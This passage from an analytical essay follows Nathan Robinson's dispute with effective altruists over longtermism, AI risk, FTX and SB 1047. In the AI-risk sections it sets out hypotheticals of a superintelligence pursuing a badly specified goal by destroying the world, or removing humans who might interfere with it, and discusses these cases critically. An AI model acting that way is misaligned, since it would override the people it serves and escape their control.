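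The weakest part of the reply is an analogy with personal identity. Philosophers disagree about whether your future self is really you, but nobody concludes that it's fine to overdose on hard drugs and leave that future self with the consequences. Wardle says that population ethics likewise shouldn't decide whether we care about the distant future. But almost every theory of personal identity implies that you shouldn't overdose, while theories of population ethics differ on the very case in dispute, a painless and voluntary extinction. Such an extinction would be wrong on the total view but not on the person-affecting view.

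Wardle also complains that critics attack utilitarianism with unrealistic examples, such as harvesting a homeless person's organs, in which we know that an abhorrent act will maximise wellbeing. In practice we never know this, and utilitarians have good reason to distrust themselves if they think they do. This is a sensible defence of how utilitarians behave, but it doesn't show that their theory is true. The complaint is also hard to reconcile with the example of a magic button that makes everyone happier and ends the human race at a set time, which is unrealistic too.

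One commenter objected that Wardle used "longtermism" and "intergenerational justice" interchangeably. The commenter said that longtermism is a specific set of positions, while people can discuss justice between generations from many points of view, including the person-affecting one. Wardle conceded that this was fair and explained that the post was meant to defend only a weak longtermism, on which future generations deserve moral consideration. Wardle doesn't claim to be a strong longtermist.

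That concession removes most of the disagreement with Robinson, who had not objected to the mild version. The two sides still disagree about whether extinction would be bad if it hurt nobody.

### Would AI kill everyone?

The disagreement about extinction affects which dangers each side prioritizes. As Wardle explains, longtermists rank climate change and nuclear war below other risks partly because they are so unlikely to kill everyone. A disaster that killed 99.9 percent of 8 billion people would leave 8 million survivors. If it killed them too, Robinson would count 8 million more deaths, making a terrible disaster slightly worse. A longtermist would also count the 70 trillion people who might have descended from them.

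But Robinson doesn't need to care about those 70 trillion to worry about AI. If it killed everyone, it would kill 8 billion people alive now. Even a 1 percent chance of that means 80 million expected deaths. Robinson isn't worried, because he doesn't believe the danger is real, and a defence of longtermism can't convince him that it is.

Bentham's Bulldog wrote a post answering a tweet by Robinson rather than "Defective Altruism". Lovely had tweeted about his own Jacobin essay, which mentions AI risk, and Robinson replied. According to the blogger, Robinson dismissed the risk because it sounds like science fiction and said there was no reason to think superintelligence will exist.

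The blogger argues from the premises that we're likely to get superintelligent AI soon and that it poses major risks. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of those premises.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that superintelligence is coming, citing the views of most AI researchers, the recent speed of progress, and a forecast based on "biological anchors", which uses comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. The blogger adds that once AI gets very good at something, it soon outperforms people easily, and concludes that we should expect it to be far smarter than us at everything within about fifty years. The blogger also argues that even someone who gives this only a 20 percent chance should take it seriously.

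The blogger argues that superintelligence would be dangerous because nobody knows how to give a machine the right goal. An AI told to cure cancer could succeed by destroying the world, since that would leave nobody with cancer. Telling it not to harm people doesn't help unless we can define harm, and a cure for cancer would change the world so much that it would harm somebody. People find loopholes even in enormously complicated laws, and a superintelligence would be better at finding them. With most goals, it would either give us no more thought than we give ants or get rid of us because we might interfere.

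The cancer example is weaker than it looks, because even an ordinary chatbot can tell that someone who asks for a cure wants the patients to survive. The harder problem is to make sure that a system much smarter than we are acts on what we want as well as understanding it. The blogger also overstates the case by saying that getting AI to do even very simple tasks "without ending the world has proved to be elusive". AI systems do simple tasks all the time without ending the world, and the worry only makes sense for systems capable enough to end it.

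### What do the surveys show?

Bentham's Bulldog relies heavily on experts but is careless with the numbers. The post first quotes a survey by Grace that put the probability of a bad outcome at 10 percent and of an "Extremely Bad" one, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. Later, it tells readers to remember that "the mean expert prediction is a 10% risk of AI wiping us out", but that is the survey quotation's figure for a bad outcome and twice its figure for extinction.

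Both numbers could be right if one is a mean and the other a median. If nine researchers put the risk at 5 percent and a tenth puts it at 55 percent, the one high estimate raises the mean to 10 percent while the median stays at 5 percent. The blogger doesn't make this distinction, though, and the word "remember" suggests that he or she mixed up the two outcomes.

The post also says that more than half of the 100 most cited AI researchers see at least a 15 percent chance that AI will be "either on balance bad or an existential catastrophe". Those are very different outcomes. Robinson expects AI to do a lot of harm, so he could think it will be bad on balance without believing that it will kill anyone's grandchildren.

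The corrected figure still doesn't support Robinson, because a 5 percent chance of extinction is far too high to ignore. If that is the chance once superintelligence exists, and the chance of superintelligence is only 20 percent, a figure the blogger calls absurdly low, the overall risk is 1 percent.

Robinson would say that these numbers are made up, like the 2 percent chance he mocked, and that guesses collected in a survey are still guesses. Researchers who build AI know more than most people about what it can do now, but they have no record of predicting extinctions that anyone could check. The surveys do show that informed people take the danger seriously, which should trouble Robinson because his article cited one expert's agreement as support for his own view.

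### Does it matter that it sounds like science fiction?

Bentham's Bulldog replies that Robinson's own fears also sound like science fiction. The post's examples are warming of more than 5 degrees and nuclear war, which the blogger says has never happened. The comparison is well chosen because these are the two threats Robinson takes most seriously, so he can't dismiss a danger just because it sounds like a film.

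It doesn't follow that AI belongs in the same category as nuclear weapons and climate change. Nuclear weapons exist, and the United States dropped two of them on Japanese cities. Physicists understand why carbon dioxide warms the planet and can measure the warming so far. Robinson makes a better argument in "Defective Altruism" than in his tweet when he complains that nobody can explain how to build a superintelligence, as physicists could with the bomb.

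The blogger only partly answers this objection. The post explains how a superintelligence with badly specified goals might do harm once it exists, but it offers forecasts and expert opinion in place of an account of how anyone would build one. The blogger argues that if most astronomers predicted that aliens with unknown goals would arrive in 50 years, it would be foolish not to prepare. That is true, but the analogy is imperfect because the astronomers could presumably point to the ships as evidence.

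A reader of the post defended the lack of detail about AI risk with a story about two monkeys in 1777. One fears that humans will take over the forest, but when the other asks how, it can suggest only machetes, guns and saws. It can't imagine dams, motorways or factories that make machines for clearing forests. The reader argued that we likewise can't expect to predict how something much smarter than us would defeat us. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who demands the exact plan, but it doesn't address Robinson's doubt about whether superintelligence will ever exist, since the monkey could see that humans existed.

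Robinson's comparison with the bomb also has a flaw. Physicists had to understand a chain reaction before they could set one off, but AI developers don't need that kind of understanding, because they train large networks on a lot of data and often find out afterwards what the result can do. People could therefore build a superintelligence before anyone can explain how it would work, so the lack of a blueprint is weaker evidence against it than Robinson thinks.

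Even if both of the blogger's premises are true, they don't show that AI should be the top priority. That also depends on whether extra people and money would reduce the danger, and on how much good they would do elsewhere. 80,000 Hours made those comparisons when it ranked AI above climate change, the ranking Robinson attacked. The post defends only the claim that the risk deserves serious attention.

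Later events have supported the blogger more than Robinson on that narrower claim. Bentham's Bulldog remarked that ChatGPT would have sounded like science fiction before people had computers at home. AI has become far more capable since Robinson's tweet, so "it sounds like science fiction" is now a poor reason to doubt that machines could overtake us. Whether they would then kill us is a separate question, and a machine's skill at maths or programming is little evidence of what it would do with power over people.

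## What did each side concede after FTX, and where did the exchange stop?

When Robinson published *Defective Altruism*, Sam Bankman-Fried was giving money to Joe Biden, Joe Manchin and the Democratic National Committee, and trying to get effective altruists elected. Robinson put his fortune at $22.5 billion. 80,000 Hours praised Bankman-Fried for founding a leading cryptocurrency exchange, to which Robinson added in brackets that he had "started a business helping people commit fraud". In a footnote, Robinson wrote that an effective altruist who gets rich from "planet-destroying cryptocurrency" is just setting more people on fire.

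FTX collapsed that November, and Robinson added an update to his article. Bankman-Fried had reportedly lost 94 percent of his net worth in a single day, and the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Justice were investigating his firm. Robinson said that collapses like this were not uncommon in crypto, told readers to "stay the hell away from it", and thought FTX's collapse might be a major blow to EA's future funding.

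Robinson was right to distrust the business, but he didn't foresee what went wrong with it. He thought crypto companies helped other people commit fraud, whereas Bankman-Fried committed it himself. Bankman-Fried is serving 25 years in federal prison for conspiracy and wire fraud, according to Beck's (2026) review of a book about him. Robinson's update mentions no charges and treats the collapse as a typical crypto crash. His objection also applied to crypto in general, so he would presumably have objected to an exchange that kept its customers' money safe.

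The FTX case exposes a weakness in the argument for earning to give, though Robinson didn't point it out. Replaceability excuses an employee, because the company would hire someone else to do the same harm, but it doesn't excuse a founder. If Bankman-Fried had never started FTX, its customers might have used another exchange, and there is no reason to think that exchange's owner would have defrauded them too.

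### What did effective altruists concede?

Well before FTX collapsed, effective altruists had started to retreat from earning to give. Robinson's original article includes MacAskill's admission that giving it so much prominence "may have been a mistake." But that admission was about publicity, and he could have made it while still thinking the argument was sound. MacAskill's 2017 advice against harmful jobs was a bigger change, because the original argument would have let people take them.

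In *Defective Altruism*, Robinson also says that the career quiz that told him to become a management consultant had disappeared from the internet, as had an EA voting guide for the Democratic presidential primary that he saw in 2019. The guide's creators had done "a bunch of math" and concluded that Cory Booker was the best candidate, partly because he favoured charter schools. These removals are weak evidence of a change of mind, since people take down web pages for many reasons.

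After the collapse, MacAskill wrote on Twitter that FTX owed some of its goodwill to ideas he had spent his career promoting, and that he was ashamed if that goodwill had helped to hide a fraud. He also said effective altruists had long warned against letting good ends justify harmful means. 80,000 Hours removed the passages on its website that held Bankman-Fried up as an example. Other effective altruists said the movement had taken his money and treated him as one of its own, so it had to work out how far it had contributed to the crime.

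These are real concessions, but they are mostly about Bankman-Fried and the people who trusted him. MacAskill argued that anyone who steals from customers has abandoned the movement's principles, whereas Robinson argued that the principles themselves lead people to do such things, unless they add exceptions that leave the philosophy empty. FTX is a problem for both arguments. The warnings didn't stop one of the movement's most celebrated donors. But if he had obeyed the rule against doing harm for the greater good, he would have spared his customers, so a version of EA with that rule is not as empty as Robinson thinks.

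No leading effective altruist seems to have conceded anything to Robinson by name after FTX. The users who started the two forum threads, *Defective Altruism article in Current Affairs Magazine* and *Defective Altruism by Nathan J Robinson in Current Affairs*, came closest to a concession about his article, but both wrote before the collapse and neither spoke for the movement.

### Robinson and Torres in 2023

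Robinson had a good opportunity to say "I told you so" in May 2023, when Current Affairs published his interview with Torres, but he didn't take it. Only Torres brought up FTX, saying that EA had $46.1 billion in committed funding before the collapse and that billions still remained for longtermist projects. If that is right, the blow Robinson predicted did not leave the movement poor.

Most of the interview repeats the attack from the previous year, including the law student, the concentration camp guard and the tax on the rich. Robinson did ask Torres to begin with a fair pitch for EA. He said that comparing charities had led to some helpful conclusions, and that he admired the movement for asking how to help others in ways that actually work. He even said, "I am a socialist because I am a lowercase effective altruist." But Robinson had already distinguished wanting one's actions to do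 good from the movement as it exists, and he still thought the movement was bad, so this isn't a concession either.

In places he was harsher than before. He told Torres that effective altruists believe "elites based out of a castle in Oxford should rule the world", and that they don't think African people are capable of deciding what is best for Africa. He quoted nobody who had said either thing. (The castle is presumably the country house near Oxford which, according to Torres, the movement bought for £15 million.)

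Torres was more careful, saying that people can be effective altruists without being utilitarians and that a number of longtermists do give money to relieve global poverty. Torres worried that longtermism itself implies present suffering matters only as far as it affects the distant future. Robinson's 2022 article would have been fairer if it had also distinguished what longtermism implies from what individual longtermists do with their money.

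The best part of the interview is near the end, when Robinson tells Torres that a longtermist would complain that the two of them had shown where the premises lead without showing which premise is false. Robinson wants to know at what point to reject the argument.

Torres gave two answers. The first was that we are clueless about the far future. People in the 1950s made laughable predictions about 2023, Torres argued, so we can hardly know what will help people in a million years, and we should work on problems we understand, such as poverty and climate change. The second was that longtermists rely on a contentious view about extinction, that it would be a catastrophe if happy people were never born. Robinson and Wardle later argued over this view.

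Cluelessness is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to influence what life is like in the year 3000, but less of one for someone trying to prevent extinction. A diplomat who averts a nuclear war doesn't need to know what people will do with the next thousand years, only that humanity is more likely to survive. Torres could still say that we don't know whether those years will be good.

Robinson's own answer was that nobody should ever maximise anything. He argued that cancer and uncontrolled economic growth both maximise themselves, and that we should aim for "the right amount" instead. This works against someone who wants as many people as possible regardless of how they live, but not against effective altruism in general, because we need some standard to tell us what the right amount is. A cook adds the right amount of salt in order to make the soup as good as possible. Similarly,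 a donor who stops buying bed nets once every family has one, and pays for vaccines instead, is trying to do as much good as possible with the money.

He also proposed leaving the long term to later generations. "We'll deal with that future when we get to it," he said. If people solve poverty and climate change first, some of their descendants can be longtermists. This is sensible for space settlement, which can wait, but not for a danger that could kill everyone within the next few decades, because no descendants would be left to take over. So Robinson's plan depends on there being no such danger, or on counting it among the urgent problems of the present. He soon began to count AI among those problems.

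### What did Robinson change his mind about?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to take some steps to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The vote was 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Robinson supported it in a Current Affairs article called "Surely AI Safety Legislation Is A No-Brainer".

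The blogger Scott Alexander, who is sympathetic to EA and supported the bill, quoted the article at length in *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* on 10 October. In the quoted passage, Robinson says he has "changed some of my opinions" about AI. He says he used to think most claims that AI would radically disrupt society, for good or ill, were "hype", because they often came from the people who had oversold cryptocurrency and some resembled science fiction.

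Using AI changed his mind. His reaction, over and over, was "Jesus, this stuff is actually very powerful". When preparing for a debate, he could ask ChatGPT to play his opponent, and it did so almost flawlessly. He criticised his fellow leftists for delighting in AI's mistakes, and suspected that many of them wanted it to be bad because nobody likes to think a machine could do their work. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* makes much the same complaint, that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and has ceded the debate to the right.

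Robinson was now worried about autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that could do a scientist's work and help someone engineer a virus far worse than COVID. In 2022 he had already written about drone swarms and ordinary people making dangerous weapons, and had expected computers to astonish us. He had also written that a core property of AI is that "it's unintelligent", but he now thought ChatGPT was better at being human than most humans.

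The bigger change is that Robinson's list of dangers includes the possibility that "badly-programmed AI will inflict some catastrophic new harm we haven't ...". Two years earlier he had dismissed the fear of badly programmed machines as "unpersuasive and stupid". A catastrophic new harm need not be extinction or a machine takeover, but he was now worried about a harm nobody had yet thought of, after previously asking for proof before anyone worried about speculative dangers.

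Robinson had also started to make the kind of inference he once mocked. In *Defective Altruism*, he made fun of 80,000 Hours for noticing that computers were getting much better at drawing cats in hoodies and inferring that they might one day be dangerous. In 2024, he noticed that chatbots had gone from laughable to superb in a few years and inferred that "this is only the start". His inference was reasonable, and the one he mocked in 2022 at least deserved an argument.

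Robinson did not mention effective altruism or longtermism in that passage, and he withdrew nothing he had said about them. He also kept his rule that we should put known problems ahead of "purely speculative potential disasters", but he now counted AI among the known problems. Someone who accepts this rule can support an AI safety bill without giving any weight to the trillions of people who might live in the future, as Robinson apparently did.

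### Scott Alexander's reply

Alexander called Robinson's article "good" and wrote that he didn't want to present it as socialists finally admitting "we were right all along", because he thought both sides had moved. Around 2010, when nobody knew what AI would look like, people like him had concentrated on a runaway superintelligence, the only risk large enough to foresee that early. They had since come to worry about bioterrorism, war between great powers and inequality as well. Robinson was already worried about military AI and lost jobs in 2022, so Alexander was acknowledging that some of the dangers on Robinson's list deserved more attention.

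Socialists had accused people who warn about AI of being stooges for technology companies, exaggerating the danger to make the product sound impressive. Alexander had dismissed this as an insult meant only to damage, but he also conceded that perhaps the socialists really believed it. He hoped the fight over SB 1047 had changed their minds, because OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the bill. Their opposition is decent evidence against the accusation, although the movement had not broken with the whole industry. Elon Musk and his AI company supported the bill, and Anthropic came round to it after the sponsors adopted its suggestions.

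The bill was also the sort of politics that Robinson had accused effective altruists of neglecting. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, co-sponsored it with a youth group and a progressive nonprofit that wanted a public computing cluster. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it. Dean Ball, a critic of the bill whom Alexander quotes, feared that the AI safety movement would become "just another generic left-wing cause". Alexander answered that allies don't have to agree about everything. After watching the companies ignore every compromise in the bill, he was starting to respect socialists for saying "That already was the compromise".

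In a footnote, Alexander said that he had clashed with Robinson before, "sometimes pretty seriously", but that Robinson was "a real person with a personality and principles". No one sympathetic to EA seems to have come closer to conceding something to Robinson by name. The remark is friendly but doesn't address earning to give, utilitarianism or extinction.

### The last exchanges

Around the beginning of 2025 Robinson interviewed Lovely, whose Jacobin essay on longtermism had started their argument on Twitter. In Current Affairs' *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?* they agree about almost everything. Robinson says that humanity is a little safer because a malicious person can't develop a plague in a garage, and that this could change if everyone had the equivalent of a thousand scientists working on their computer. In his tweet to Lovely, he had treated sounding like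 science fiction as a reason to dismiss a danger. In the interview he admits that killer robots sound "silly and like science fiction", but says that a humanoid robot Musk had demonstrated alarmed him, because someone would eventually give it a weapon and tell it to exterminate a village.

Robinson told Lovely, "I understand now better than I did" why someone would pay so much attention to AI's potential downsides. He also said that taking safety seriously had few drawbacks, because if the risks never materialise, so much the better. That is close to the argument from a 2 percent chance of disaster that he had ridiculed in 2022. He had good reason to find it more persuasive now, because he thought the danger was more likely and the proposed precaution was regulating large companies, which a socialist would welcome anyway.

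Lovely raised the danger that had divided them, a system more capable than humans that nobody can control. He compared humanity to an anthill in the way of a hydroelectric dam. Robinson moved on to Newsom's veto without accepting or rejecting the point. Earlier he had said the issue was very serious whatever one believed about how capable AI would eventually become. He disagreed with Lovely only about whether an international agreement was "utopian", pointing out that the United States had negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union.

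Neither Robinson nor Lovely mentioned effective altruism or longtermism in the Current Affairs interview, although Lovely believes in both. In his article on pronatalism, also from early 2025, Robinson still did not consider humanity's eventual extinction a moral concern. Wardle's reply, which reached the EA Forum on 22 March 2025, seems to be the last direct answer to Robinson from a defender of longtermism, and Robinson doesn't appear to have responded.

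Robinson and his magazine, *Current Affairs*, have kept writing about AI. By September 2026 the magazine had published *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. The subtitle leaves open whether AI will cause our extinction but says that it "clearly risks causing many kinds of catastrophic harms". It then asks why we give "ruthless private companies" such power over the future.

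In his most recent piece, *Why We're Banning AI* (October 2026), Robinson announces that Current Affairs will remain "handmade". Werdmuller (2026), in *Current Affairs says it's banning AI*, points out that the ban is narrower than the headline suggests, because staff can still get help from AI with an article as long as people do the writing and illustration. Robinson wants technology to help workers without replacing them, and doesn't want readers to mistake the output of "disembodied mathematical formulas" for somebody's thoughts.

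In 2022 Robinson was delighted with the cars an image generator drew for him in the style of the architect Antoni Gaudí, and he looked forward to new Beatles songs. He told Lovely that only the state or "a well-organized and militant union" might control a corporation. The magazine has put its ban in its union contract.
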